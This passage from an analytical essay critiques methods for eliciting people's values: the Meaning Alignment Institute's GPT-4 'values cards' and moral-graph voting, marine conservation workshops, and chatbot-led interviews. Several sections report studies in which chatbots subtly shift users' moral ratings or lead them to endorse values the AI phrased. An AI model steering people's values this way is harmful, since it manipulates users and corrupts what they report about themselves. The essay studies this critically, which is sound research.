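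Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They ask people what values they themselves would use in replying, although a language model will be the one to use them, and they note that an AI in a therapist's role might need different values from a human therapist. In practice the cards mix values for a person with values for a model. One card from the parenting scenario, "Igniting Curiosity", begins with what ChatGPT should aim to do, and then lists moments when the user's eyes light up with interest. A teacher or a grandmother could notice that, but not a chatbot that reads typed messages. Perhaps the detail came from somebody's own experience, which the questions about personal history are meant to draw out, or perhaps GPT-4 added it.

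The scenarios also differ in how much they can draw on participants' own lives. Many people have raised a child or feared a pregnancy. The message about weapons might bring out someone's respect for accuracy, but it seems unlikely to reveal what they would miss if they lost it. At best, the trial elicited people's values, and it revealed sources of meaning only when a participant happened to tell a story about one.

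### Are practised values hard to fake?

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a card is harder to make up than a slogan, because a rousing speech or pressure from friends can't give participants the familiarity that comes from living by a value. They don't expect the cards to stop participants who set out to deceive.

This is a good argument about Walt. A man who has never sat with a struggling child, or been one, probably wouldn't think of the pencil stopping. But the argument works only if the participant supplies the details, and in the trial GPT-4 could supply them. It has learned from a great deal of writing how devout Christians, strict fathers and patient teachers describe what they notice. It can write a convincing list for a life that nobody in the conversation has led, and the participant only has to like it. Loyalty and blessing are plausible things for a Christian to feel, so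 the woman's acceptance of them proves little.

In a July 2024 talk, Klingefjord told the audience they could ignore a card's title and description, because these are generated, and should look at the attentional policies. The policies are also generated, and although they may be closer to what the person said, they weren't very close in the published interview.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Our Tech* says the chatbot double-checks that it is not "incepting" values in people's minds or settling on one that just sounds good, but no question in the published interview does this. Any interviewer would find it hard to check this in conversation, since people who have just adopted a suggested value will often sincerely report that they held it all along.

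A small experiment suggests that the worry is plausible. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were and then discussed them with a chatbot instructed to make harsh judges more lenient and lenient ones harsher. Their ratings shifted and the change lasted, though only 47 people took part in the follow-up. The institute's chatbot probably had less influence, because it wasn't trying to persuade people. But it restated each of the woman's answers in its own words before asking about them, and by the end she was mostly agreeing with its restatements.

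In their criticism of free text, Edelman and colleagues point out that satisfied users may have had their preferences captured well or may have been subtly manipulated, "with no clear way to tell the difference." The 89.1% figure also measures satisfaction, and the trial provides no way to determine which of the two happened.

A reader could easily check how serious this is by looking, for each line on a card, for words in the interview that the participant typed before the chatbot had suggested anything similar. The pencil would pass this test, but loyalty and blessing would fail. If most lines on most cards passed, the argument that practised values are hard to fake would be much stronger.

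### Tests the trial left out

Klingefjord and colleagues did not test whether participants could tell their own values card from someone else's. GPT-4 had merged cards from different interviews into shared ones, and 95% of the people asked about their shared card felt that it represented them well. This is good evidence that many Americans hold the same few dozen values if GPT-4 was right to merge the cards, but if it merged them too readily, the result shows how willingly people accept a card written for a stranger. One more screen could have helped settle this by showing each participant the card from their own interview, the shared card and an unrelated one, and asking which was theirs. Experiments on false recognition suggest that some would have picked wrongly.

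In another step, participants looked at other people's cards from all three scenarios and selected those that ChatGPT would be wise to apply in the scenario they had picked. They selected 38.2% of the cards from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from the others. Klingefjord and colleagues take this to show that the values carry over to new situations. That is plausible, although the software had also chosen the cards for their similarity to the participant's own, which would help them to fit. Participants passed over about 62% of the cards, so they did discriminate between them and didn't simply approve of every well-written one. But they were judging what would be wise for ChatGPT, not whether a card described them.

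The trial didn't test whether its results would hold over time either. Each person had one interview and answered the survey straight afterwards. On another day, the chatbot might have followed up on the Christian woman's concern for how others would feel instead of asking about the Bible, and she might have got a different card.

Researchers could have shown participants several possible replies to the girl or the parent and checked whether their cards predicted their choice. The Meaning Alignment Institute planned something similar. It would write replies based on the cards and check that people felt the replies represented their values as they had meant them. A reply that encouraged a Buddhist in his faith would have immediately shown what was wrong with the woman's card.

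Other researchers have since built such tests into their own tools. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants rated an AI's replies without knowing whether each was based on their own chats, an opposite personality or a random one. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people played a role-playing game and answered ten yes-or-no questions a few days later. The researchers compared their answers with a language model's predictions.

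### What the institute did next

There seems to have been no replication. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that it remained to be seen how well the interview would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The Meaning Alignment Institute had hoped for a worldwide run with 100 scenarios instead of three, and estimated that recruiting participants and running the model would cost $50,000. In 2024 it was training a chatbot on a new, larger set of values. But in December 2025 Edelman and colleagues were still citing the American trial as their evidence, and the posts the institute lists up to February 2026 include no second trial. A newer model would probably handle the interview better than GPT-4 did and be less likely to misdescribe its purpose. It would also write more attractive cards, so a test of discrimination would be more necessary.

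The institute's later tools ask people about their own lives, which better suits anyone trying to articulate a source of meaning. At the end of 2023, it released a customised version of ChatGPT that helped people with their New Year's resolutions by asking what their values were and how they could build their lives around those values.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Meaning Economy Proposal* is far more ambitious. It asks for $195,000 to test a new kind of middleman between buyers and sellers, which would pay sellers according to how much they benefit their customers, much as some health insurers pay hospitals for keeping people well. To find out what benefits customers, an AI would interview them about what they find meaningful. The interviewer's influence on their answers would then be worth money. For example, a chain of gyms would earn more if its customers came to describe what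 they care about in terms that gyms can easily satisfy, so it would have a strong incentive to influence their wording.

In August 2025 the Meaning Alignment Institute began looking for people to test a social app that would support this research. *Looking for testers for a Social App*, by Edelman and Klingefjord, describes an AI that asks what would be meaningful with a particular friend and suggests small activities to do together. If these go well, it tries to help the person schedule time with friends around what is meaningful. The announcement came before any testing, and the institute's later posts do not report results.

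Unlike the 2023 trial, the app requires people to try it in person with a friend or two. Suppose Ruth tells it that she and Dan should stop performing for each other, and it suggests that they each describe something that went badly that week. Ruth describes a meeting where she lost her temper, and makes the story so funny that Dan can't stop laughing. She might well give the app the top rating for understanding her, but Dan, who has known her for years, could point out that she has just performed for him.

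## Asking participants which value is wiser

A chatbot could use Walt's card, about keeping a child company and noticing when the child gets stuck, to answer a worried parent much as Walt would. But other people who picked the parenting message ended up with cards about discipline, curiosity or a healthy family, and one reply can't follow all of them. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that an average would settle on "the fat middle of wisdom". They also decided against using the most popular card, because a head count ignores which value suits which context and because people's values improve as they learn.

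In the second stage of the 500-person trial, the participants, who never met each other, judged whether someone who moved from one value to another had become wiser. Their answers produced a moral graph, a network of values cards in which each link records that participants judged one value wiser than another in a given context.

### What "wiser" means

Klingefjord and colleagues define "wiser" narrowly. A person considers one value wiser than another in some context if, after learning to choose by it, they no longer need to choose by the other one there. The new value may clarify what was important about the old one, or balance the old one against something else that matters.

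The idea of clarifying a value comes from Taylor, who calls it an epistemic gain. Suppose Ruth has always tried to keep lunch pleasant for her friends. One day she realises that she did this so they would feel at ease with her, and that they relax more when she admits to a bad week than when she is relentlessly cheerful. She can stop thinking about pleasantness, because she now looks directly for whether her friends are at ease.

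The idea of balancing comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who asks in *All Things Considered* (2004) how people can weigh very different merits against each other. A hiring committee might compare an original philosopher with one who knows more history, and conclude that the first is better all things considered. Chang thinks the committee is judging by a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent, which includes originality and historical sensitivity and determines how much each counts. She thinks a diner does something similar when weighing cost, health and taste, although the value that covers all three has no name. She argues that values can exist for a long time without names, and gives sexual harassment as an example of a disvalue that people used to describe only as behaving like a jerk.

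Ruth has this kind of conflict when she wants to warn Dan about the rent but also wants him to feel free to say he is frightened. A more comprehensive value might lead her to first ask what worries him, and to bring up the rent only if he hasn't thought of it.

Two of Chang's views fit the moral graph well. She holds that the relative importance of two values depends on the circumstances, and each link in the graph likewise has its own context. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, she also denies that any single value settles every conflict between morality and self-interest, and in the graph no card has to be judged wiser in every context. But Chang is explaining what makes a choice rational, and she says a person can choose rationally without having the comprehensive value in mind. A values card lists what somebody attends to, so it can't record a comprehensive value that guides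 nobody's attention.

Other philosophers think no comprehensive value is needed. On the simplest rival view, values just have certain weights in a given situation, much as gravity and electromagnetism act together without a third force that includes them both. Chang replies that philosophical talent clearly accounts for the weights in the hiring case, so her opponents must explain why nothing similar does so in other cases. *Problematic Arguments For Comprehensive Values* disputes her defence. If the rival view is right, Ruth could correctly weigh the rent against Dan's fear at every lunch without having a wiser value to put on a card.

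### From two cards to a link

GPT-4 did most of the work of finding possible links:

1. It grouped cards that could plausibly be more and less wise versions of each other.
2. For a pair of cards, it wrote down what both values were really about, what had become clearer about the first, and how the things a person attends to would change.
3. It turned these notes into a short story about somebody who moves from one value to the other in a context such as "when motivation is an issue".
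4. The software showed each participant three stories on themes close to their own card, together with the cards involved. Participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser, with "not sure" as an option.
5. If a majority said yes, the software drew a link to the wiser card.

The published example is a move from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity". GPT-4's notes describe both values as being about achievement and personal growth, which curiosity could drive better. In the story, the narrator sticks to routines and ends up exhausted. After a chat with a friend about astronomy, the narrator happily reads for hours without needing discipline. Participants agreed that this move was a gain in wisdom. They found no such relation between curiosity and a healthy family environment. Klingefjord and colleagues would call a move between those two a "shift in focus", because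 the person would have decided that something else matters.

Klingefjord and colleagues wrote the instructions so that the stories would suggest the definition of "wiser", and participants didn't have to apply it themselves when judging the stories. The researchers admit this doesn't guarantee that people meant the same thing by the word.

The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report describes a stricter rule than a bare majority. The software rejected a link if a substantial minority thought it should run the other way, or if the answers had high entropy, meaning they were widely scattered. With four possible answers (wiser, less wise, unrelated and unsure), entropy ranges from zero if everyone agrees to two bits if the answers split evenly. In that report, 71 possible links had enough votes to consider, and disagreement about direction eliminated only two. The later paper counts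 100 links and says that unresolved conflicts led to omissions about 4% of the time, but neither document explains why the figures differ.

Few people voted on each link. Five hundred participants reading three stories each could give at most 1,500 judgments, or an average of 15 for each of 100 links. If 10 of 15 readers said yes, the share of all Americans who would agree could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

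### Letting votes build on each other

Klingefjord and colleagues picked the winning cards in each context with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages. A page scores highly if other pages link to it, and more highly if those pages also have high scores. In the moral graph, a link from a less wise card to a wiser one counts like a link between web pages.

Suppose one link runs from card B to card A, and another from A to card D. A and D have one vote each, so a simple count leaves them tied. The votes are the paper's example, but the arithmetic is this report's own. Imagine a reader who moves from card to card, following a link 85% of the time (the usual "damping" of 0.85) and otherwise jumping to any of the three at random. D has no outgoing link, so from there the reader always jumps at random, which shares D's score equally among the cards. A card's score is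 the share of time the reader spends on it:

- B = 0.05 + 0.85 × D/3 ≈ 0.18
- A = 0.05 + 0.85 × (B + D/3) ≈ 0.34
- D = 0.05 + 0.85 × (A + D/3) ≈ 0.47

D wins because the vote for A also helps D, which people judged wiser than A. If a fourth card, C, also linked to A, then A would have two votes and D only one, but D would still lead by about 0.41 to 0.34. A mistaken link near the top of a chain can therefore decide the winner, even if only a dozen people voted on it.

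The Meaning Alignment Institute defends this way of counting with an example in its 2023 design. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks Carla's is wiser than hers. Alice has in effect said that Betty is wise about this subject, so it seems fair to count Alice's vote towards Carla's value too.

That is reasonable if Alice trusts Betty's judgment. But she may simply like Betty's value, and she may have read Carla's card and disliked it. The argument is weaker still in the trial, where participants voted on invented narrators, so the people who linked Betty's card to Carla's may not have included Betty or anyone who had lived by her value. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume votes carry over in this way and that this needs more research. They could test it by asking people with card B what they think of card D.

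The researchers used the abortion scenario to test whether PageRank ranks experts' values highly. They treated people who had had or considered an abortion as experts, and found 60 conversations in which participants mentioned this. These conversations produced 20 different cards. The most common was "Informed Autonomy", at 22%. As the researchers counted links from more participants, this card rose to the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in a simple vote count.

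This result is encouraging, but it concerns one card from about 13 conversations. The paper doesn't track the other 19 cards, which came from most of the experts. The Christian woman from the published interview presumably also counts as an expert, because she had a pregnancy scare in college, but her card, "Religious Adherence", lost to another card.

### What participants thought of the result

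The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. After the voting, Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants their own card with two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise. Eighty-nine percent agreed that their card was placed fairly.

The paper's abstract describes this as 89% of participants thinking the final graph was fair, although the question was only about one card's position. An appendix goes further, saying that in 89% of cases, people with a less wise card endorsed the winning card over their own. But people can accept that their card lost fairly without agreeing that the winning card is wiser.

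Participants judged the card "Faith-anchored personal growth" wiser than "Religious Adherence". Under the new card, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. Some believers would say this clarifies what they already cared about. The woman in the interview might not, because she said the Bible gives guidance for almost any circumstance. If the new card has her consult her conscience where she used to consult the Bible, she could fairly call it a shift in focus. The paper doesn't report whether she accepted it.

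In the same survey, 70.3% of participants said they had learned something about other people's values, and 75.2% said they had gained respect for the other participants. The Meaning Alignment Institute reports that Democrats gained more respect than Republicans. It describes the result as respect "across the political divide", though it says the question asked about other participants in general.

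Klingefjord and colleagues compare the stories to deliberation, in which people consider other people's reasons before giving or revising their own judgment. The values in the stories came from other participants' interviews, but GPT-4 made up the reasons for moving from one value to another. Participants who gained respect for a stranger may have been responding partly to GPT-4's reasoning, whereas in a face-to-face group they could have asked the stranger about their reasons.

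### Wisdom or a good story

GPT-4's instructions were biased towards curiosity before anyone had read the astronomy story, because GPT-4 had to say what was clarified about the first value even if nothing was.

The story also leaves out what makes the parent's problem hard. Its narrator discovers an interest in astronomy, but the boy in the scenario already spends all his time at the computer, on something that interests him. Walt would object that curiosity won't get the boy through dull sums, and that getting through them is how he learns that he can. By Chang's standard, a more comprehensive value would include discipline and determine when it matters, whereas in the story discipline becomes unnecessary.

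A story could easily run the other way. A woman follows her curiosity from astronomy to the cello to Portuguese and never gets good at any of them. Then a strict teacher has her practise scales every morning for a year, and she plays a whole sonata for the first time. Many readers would say that she became wiser too. Researchers could show each story to half of the participants. If both stories won majorities, the votes would mostly measure how persuasively GPT-4 writes. If a majority accepted only the move to curiosity, the link would have much better support. Neither the paper nor the October report describes such a comparison.

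The graph contains a cycle when people judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C, and C wiser than A. The Meaning Alignment Institute expected cycles if groups were fighting over who should win, since each group would vote for its own value regardless of the story. The trial produced only one small cycle, and the researchers ignored its links when calculating the results.

However, participants who said yes to every well-written story would also produce few cycles, provided GPT-4 was fairly consistent about which values it presented as wiser. The graph also has few places where a cycle could form. Its 85 cards make 3,570 pairs. Many of these pairs are unrelated, but 100 links leave most of the related ones untested. Even three cards that are all linked to one another would form a cycle only one time in four if the directions were random.

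Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may bias their method, and that nobody knows how far a convincing story can sway people. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' conversations. This would be a big improvement, because the narrator would have lived by both values. It would also show that the vote could contradict the definition. Under the definition, a value is wiser for a person who has learned to choose by it and no longer needs the old one. The Christian woman told the chatbot such a story: she used to think mainly of herself and later came to rely on the Bible. She believes she became wiser. If a majority of participants disagreed, the graph would have no link for the change she describes, even though she is the only one of them who has lived it.

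### Whether the values carry over

Participants selected cards from their own scenario and from the other two at nearly the same rate (38.2% and 38.3%), which Klingefjord and colleagues take as evidence that values generalize to new situations. But participants would have produced the same figures if they had picked the most attractive cards without thinking much about the girl or the parent. Each participant was offered six cards and selected two or three on average. Careful participants would probably have shown at least a slight preference for cards from their own scenario. For example, "Igniting Curiosity" suits a boy who won't do his homework, but it fits poorly with a question about the rioters' weapons.

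The way the software picked the six cards may explain why no such preference appeared. It started with the 12 cards that had the most votes per viewing, added the 12 newest, and kept the six closest in theme to the participant's own card. This probably removed many cards that would have seemed out of place. The result therefore applies more to popular or recent cards on a familiar theme than to all 85.

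If the cards suit every scenario equally well, that also counts against the claim that values are highly contextual. Klingefjord and colleagues could reply that contexts recur across scenarios, since a frightened girl and an exhausted parent may both be in distress. That seems right, so a better test would be to add cards that fit the theme but not the context, and see whether participants leave them out.

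### What became of the larger graph

The Meaning Alignment Institute planned a worldwide graph after the trial, but replaced it with what its project list calls a "large-scale synthetic moral graph". The new plan no longer depended on interviewing people for data. In his grant proposal, *Wise AI*, Klingefjord promised synthetic data, a trained model and an academic paper within four to six months. His final report on the grant gives no results. It says the project got the rest of its funding elsewhere and refers readers to the institute's newsletter.

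The Meaning Alignment Institute presented a model, WiseLLaMa-8B, in December 2024. To make its training data, the researchers collected questions and had a strong language model work out what situation each user was in and what would be wise to attend to. They also checked that these considerations were constitutive. They don't mention interviewing people about their values or asking them to vote on which values were wiser. 78 people recruited online then evaluated the model's replies and found them more interesting and novel, but the institute calls the findings "by no means conclusive".

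The Meaning Alignment Institute's model *WiseLLama-8B* was trained on synthetic data and has no accompanying paper, according to its download page. In one example on the page, the model responds to the situation "forbidden thrills" by recommending extreme sports, based on the value of attending to feelings of being fully alive. Somebody could hold that value, but nobody had to recognise it as their own before it went into the model.

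In July 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* announced a broader research programme on aligning institutions as well as AI with what people value.

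## Workshops where people discuss their values face to face

People in a workshop can question each other about their values, which they couldn't do in the moral graph trial. Walt could ask a woman why she puts curiosity first, and she could ask him about the pencil. Kenter, Jobstvogt and colleagues ran 11 such workshops with scuba divers and sea anglers in England and Scotland in 2013, and describe them in *The impact of information, value-deliberation and group-based decision-making on values* (2016).

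The UK was planning new marine protected areas, and the researchers wanted to know how much such places are worth to the people who use them, and why people gave the prices they did. They use "transcendental values" for a person's general principles and life goals, and "contextual values" for how much something matters in a particular case, such as one stretch of seabed. Transcendental values are close to values in Schwartz's sense, so a workshop can reveal them and still leave them as vague as "honest".

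### Four hours with divers and anglers

In the winter before the workshops, 1,683 divers and anglers filled in an online survey. Each looked at four invented sites, described by their seabed, wildlife, wrecks, access and fishing restrictions, and said how large a one-off donation they would make to a local trust to protect each site. They also rated how important various values were to them and how much they benefited from their favourite places by the sea. In the spring, 130 people came to the workshops. Of these, 95 had also done the survey, and two thirds of those 95 were divers.

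Each workshop lasted about four hours and mixed the divers with the anglers:

1. Facilitators gave a short presentation on the planned protected areas, and the group discussed marine habitats and species.
2. Participants priced four sites on their own. The group then discussed what donation it would be fair to ask of divers and anglers, and agreed on a figure or voted.
3. Participants spent a minute thinking about their favourite marine sites. On a sheet listing six kinds of benefit, they ticked those that fitted their experiences there, and then told the group a story about one of the places.
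4. They received a "values compass", a list of Schwartz's values, and circled the five most important to them. Those who wished to share their choices did so, and the group discussed how the values related to their stories, their sport and the prices they had given.
5. They priced four new sites, first alone and then as a group.

The stories and the compass together took about 40 minutes. The workshops averaged 12 people, so nobody can have had more than a few minutes to explain what mattered to them, whereas la Cour and Schnell give one person an hour.

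### What changed

| When people gave the price | What they were pricing | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Online survey | their own donation | £8.86 |
| After the information | their own donation | £9.22 |
| After the information, in the group | a fair donation to ask for | £5.72 |
| After the stories and compass | their own donation | £7.28 |
| After the stories and compass, in the group | a fair donation to ask for | £4.30 |

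After telling each other how much the sea meant to them, participants offered less money to protect it. Kenter and colleagues explain that participants had become more critical of the sites. For example, they thought it unfair to ask for a large donation towards a site that some divers and anglers would be unable to reach. This explanation is plausible, because at least 60% of people in the workshops said they had based their price on what protecting the site was worth, compared with only 26% in the survey.

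But the workshops had no comparison group, and everybody did the activities in the same order. Participants also answered a different question as a group than they did alone. Valuing Nature's *Demystifying shared and social values* points out that people may express different values as householders than as members of an interest group. A diver could be willing to give £10 herself and think £5 is a fair amount to ask of everyone, without having changed her mind.

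The prices also come from only 52 of the 95 participants, because the researchers excluded the 45% who had at some stage given a "protest" answer, such as that the money should come from taxes. Excluding them makes sense when estimating a price, but it is a poor way to study values. Someone who refuses to donate because he thinks everyone has a duty to look after the sea has told the researchers more about his values than someone who offers £10.

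The ratings of values, which include the protesters, changed less. On a scale from −1 (opposed to the value) to 8, the average for egoistic values such as authority and influence fell from 2.86 in the survey to 2.25 at the workshop, a little under half a standard deviation. Altruistic values, such as equality and social justice, fell from 4.85 to 4.46. Values concerning nature stayed about the same, at 5.02 and 5.07. Some people may have understood themselves better by the time of the workshop ratings, or an afternoon of stories about seals may have made authority seem less important. The researchers did not ask again later, so we can't tell whether the ratings went back up.

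Kenter and colleagues argue that the workshops brought out values that were already important to people. Their main evidence is that people who had reported more benefit from the sea in the winter survey voted for higher prices in the groups, although their survey scores did not predict the prices they gave alone. The researchers credit the stories and the compass, but the connection was nearly as strong in the first group vote, before anyone had told a story (a regression coefficient of 0.27, against 0.31 in the last vote). Voting as a group, or thinking about what is fair, therefore seems a more likely cause than the storytelling.

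### How another person's story helps

The stories are better evidence that the workshops helped people say what they care about. One diver described a dive on which the water suddenly cleared and he found himself in what seemed like a cathedral, lit up by anemones. He was crying when he came out. He had added "religious" to the sheet of benefits, which he found strange because he is an atheist. A questionnaire would have recorded a high score for spirituality, but not why that was surprising.

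A story can also help the people who hear it. Suppose Walt, a sea angler, is at one of these workshops. One of the real anglers described taking children fishing, including a 17-year-old who had been to the beach only twice. The angler told them to watch the seagulls, which were following small fish that a school of bass had driven to the surface. Hearing this might remind Walt of the boy next door, whom he once taught to tie a hook and hasn't thought about for years.

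Walt might learn as much from a story unlike his own. When divers talked about the trust between people who dive together, an angler said that anglers often just want to be on their own. Walt may never have needed to say this, because everyone he fishes with already knows it. Another person may also give him words he lacked. One angler liked to take binoculars and watch the terns, and said that "you don't have to catch a fish on a good day". Hearing this might give Walt another way to describe the days he came home without a fish, which for years he has put down to bad luck when talking to other people.

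*Values shift in response to social learning through deliberation about protected areas* (Andrade, van Riper and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar benefit from a slower discussion. In early 2021, 35 people living near Denali National Park in Alaska spent four weeks in an online forum. Each week they answered a question about the region and replied to at least three other people, and in the third week they wrote about their personal values. At the end, the benefit they mentioned most often was a better understanding of one another. Many were surprised by how much they had in common. One admitted to having sorted everybody into a few camps, such as those who wanted development and those who wanted preservation. The researchers also say that the discussion helped some participants describe their values for the landscape in a more nuanced and coherent way.

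That last finding is the most relevant, but the researchers don't count how many people it applies to. Their figures come from questionnaires before and after the forum, and show only small changes. On a five-point scale, the average rating of each of the 12 guiding principles, such as equality or enjoying life, changed by no more than 0.19. Ratings of what people valued about the region changed slightly more. For example, its spiritual significance rose from 3.94 to 4.23, while the importance of intact ecosystems fell from 4.66 to 4.34. Individual changes may have cancelled out in these averages. The forum also had no comparison group, and several months of a pandemic passed between the two questionnaires.

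### How a group distorts

In the divers' and anglers' workshops, some of the words people used came from the facilitators. Before telling their stories, participants ticked items on a sheet that included "feeling free", "clearing your head" and "feeling like these places are part of your personal identity". One angler then told the group about fishing on a snowy night, when a seal hauled itself onto the gravel and two foxes came scavenging along the tide line. He concluded that such places become part of your identity and make him feel free. Both conclusions were on the sheet. They may still be true, and the sheet may have helped him see that, but his story is weaker evidence that anglers value freedom and identity than it would be if he hadn't seen the sheet first.

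The compass raises the same problem. "Honest" was among the values people circled most often, although it did not come up explicitly in their stories. Kenter and colleagues think Schwartz's theory would predict this, since people who hold one value tend to hold its neighbours. But people may also have circled "honest" because it is an easy word to choose, whatever they had been talking about.

Outspoken participants may also have influenced others. At some workshops, people who objected to paying said so in the questions after the opening presentation, before anyone had given a price. Protest answers of this kind rose from 15% in the survey to 26% at that stage. Kenter and colleagues accept that the objectors may have encouraged others, but also suggest that the presentation put anglers off the policy, or that people had thought about it for longer. Separating these explanations would require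 running some workshops in which the objectors speak later. Two facilitators led each workshop and worked to keep everyone involved and dominant people in check, but they could hardly remove any influence from objections that people had already heard.

People can also adopt a group's definitions. *Social learning as a link between the individual* (2023) describes a workshop at which 25 experts discussed what "social values" means and answered three surveys over time. Those with a weaker grasp of the concept were more likely to change their definition afterwards, and they moved slightly towards definitions that others held more firmly. This is sensible for a technical term, which confident people may well understand better, but more worrying when people are discussing their own lives. Someone who is unsure what she loves about the sea has no reason to think that a more confident diver knows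 what she loves about it.

Participants' wish to look good probably explains less than one might expect. If they had been trying to impress the room, their ratings for equality and social justice should have risen, but they fell. Kenter and colleagues add that participants whose friends and family supported conservation gave lower prices in the workshops. This evidence is weaker, because participants would have wanted to impress the other divers and anglers there rather than their friends and family.

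Who takes part may matter more than any of this. All the participants were divers or anglers. As the day went on, the groups gave more weight to restrictions on trawling and dredging, and became less willing to pay for sites that restricted their own access. When they discussed social justice, they talked about anglers on low incomes losing a place to fish, and about commercial boats getting away with destroying the seabed. If the owner of a small trawler had told a story about the boat his father left him, the participants might have circled the same words on the compass but meant something different by them.

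### Groups that practise articulating values

Some former students of Joe Edelman's course and others interested in it have practised finding values together. In a talk published by the School for Social Design, where he taught, Edelman said local chapters in Berlin, San Francisco and Austin were already helping people become "values articulate". He wanted chapters in more cities and hoped the course would eventually become unnecessary.

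Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Want to learn this is a social environment?* gives a plan for such meetings. People first do the reading and exercises alone, then meet to make values cards from their own meaningful experiences, comment on one another's cards and play some of the course's games. The course allows much more time than the British workshops did. Human Systems' *Skills Dojo* sets aside seven hours for learning to recognise one's own values and tell them apart from goals, feelings, norms and ideological commitments.

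In the game *Guess My Motive*, players secretly write down ways they act and whether each comes from a goal, a fear, other people's expectations or a value. They read out only the way they act, and the others guess the motive. Dan might read out "careful". Ruth, who has seen him check a report four times before sending it to their boss, guesses fear. He had written it under values, and was thinking of his loaf. Both could be right, and the difference gives them something to talk about. Because Dan writes his answer down before anyone speaks, the others can't influence it, as they could the stories in the workshops. In another game, *Out of Character*, players try acting out a trait they are afraid of being seen to have, and the group looks for what is good about it. That might help somebody whose public values are mostly a defence.

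Edelman reports no outcomes from the chapters, so it is unclear whether members learn to describe their values more accurately or only more fluently. They may only become more fluent, because he wants the movement to spread a new vocabulary, as feminism and effective altruism did, and people who comment on each other's cards every month will learn what a good card sounds like. If Ruth brought her promise to Irene to a meeting, somebody might explain that it was a norm and help her write a card about being present with people she loves. She might go home pleased with the card, even though she had wanted to talk about the promise.

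### Adding a chatbot to the discussion

Researchers have begun to use language models to prepare people for group discussions and to chair them, but they have mostly measured things other than values. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), participants read about a policy and then talked it over with a chatbot, followed written instructions for reflecting on it, or watched a seven-minute video. They then discussed the policy anonymously in groups. The researchers measured the quality of the discussion, how certain and prepared people felt, how well they understood the policy, and how much empathy they had. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups decided how to divide money between charities, some of them with a language model as mediator. After each round, participants said whether they were satisfied and whether they felt heard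 and understood. These ratings don't measure whether the mediator represented people's views accurately, since a person can feel understood even when the mediator has changed her meaning by rephrasing it.

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured personal values, though most of their participants talked alone with a chatbot. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Most participants first discussed one of the dilemmas for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers instructed the chatbot to help participants think without recommending a decision or promoting any value. The rest read a fixed list of considerations produced by the same models. Everyone filled in a Schwartz values questionnaire before this task, right after it, and again after advising on another dilemma without a chatbot.

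Right after the conversation, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, especially success and power, than people who had only read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, and had almost disappeared by the end of the next task. People's opinions of the chatbot did not predict how far their values shifted, so asking whether they had found it pushy would not have revealed the effect.

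The divers' and anglers' egoistic values moved in the opposite direction, by a similar amount. The tasks and questionnaires differed too much to compare directly, but the similar size is a reason for caution. If a ten-minute chat that names no values can shift people's ratings this far for a few minutes, a shift at the end of a four-hour workshop doesn't show that the participants discovered anything.

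### Discovered or borrowed

Suppose a researcher asks Walt, a week before the workshop, to write down privately why he fishes, and he writes "peace and quiet". After hearing the story about the children and the seagulls, he writes that he loves passing on what he knows. The story may have reminded him of something he had long cared about, or he may have admired the man who told it and wanted to be like him. The researcher can tell from the two statements that something changed during the afternoon, but not which of these happened.

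A third private statement, months later, would help distinguish between these explanations. If Walt has gone back to writing about peace and quiet, he probably borrowed the other answer, though he may also have discovered something and forgotten it. If he writes about passing things on again, in different words and with new examples, he probably does hold the value by then. The follow-up has to come late enough for the workshop's immediate influence to fade. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise that still had detectable effects on people's reported values four weeks later. The follow-up should also take place away from the group, which would be hard to arrange for members of a chapter who meet regularly.

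Even if Walt's answer lasts, he may not have held the value before the workshop. To find out, the researcher needs evidence from earlier in his life. She could ask when he last passed something on and check with the boy next door, who may still have the reel Walt gave him. She could also compare workshops, since each group heard different stories. If people who heard about the fishing trip write about teaching others far more often than people in the other ten workshops, the story influenced them. It probably reminded them of a value they already held if they can also name occasions from years before, but if all their examples date from after the workshop, they probably learned the value there.

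It may not matter much to Walt whether the discussion revealed his value or created it. His father taught him to sit with a struggling child, and nobody would say that makes the value any less his. *The Deliberative Value Formation model* (Kenter, Reed and Fazey) starts from the increasingly common argument that people have no ready-made values for things as complex as an ecosystem. If that is right, a good discussion ought to give people values they did not have before. But then the researchers can't present the result as what divers and anglers cared about all along, and the government would need to know that a different 12 people, hearing different stories, might have come to care about something else.

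## AI interviews about meaning in life

People interviewed alone can't borrow a value from the next person's story, and they have little to borrow from an interviewer who never suggests an answer. Friedrich Geiecke and Xavier Jaravel of the London School of Economics tried to build such an interviewer with AI and used it to ask Americans what makes their lives meaningful (*Conversations at Scale*, 2025). In August 2024 they recruited 466 people through Prolific, matched to the US population by age, income, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. They randomly assigned each person to a typed interview with OpenAI's GPT-4o or to a page of text boxes, and 211 people did the interview.

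This chatbot asks people about their own lives and never writes a statement for them to approve, whereas the chatbot that wrote values cards asked mostly about how ChatGPT should behave.

### The interviewer's rules

Most of the AI's instructions come from *Qualitative Literacy*, a 2022 book by the sociologists Mario Small and Jessica Calarco on how to judge interview research. The AI has to let people bring up topics themselves. It may ask why something is important to them or what an experience was like, but it must never suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme".

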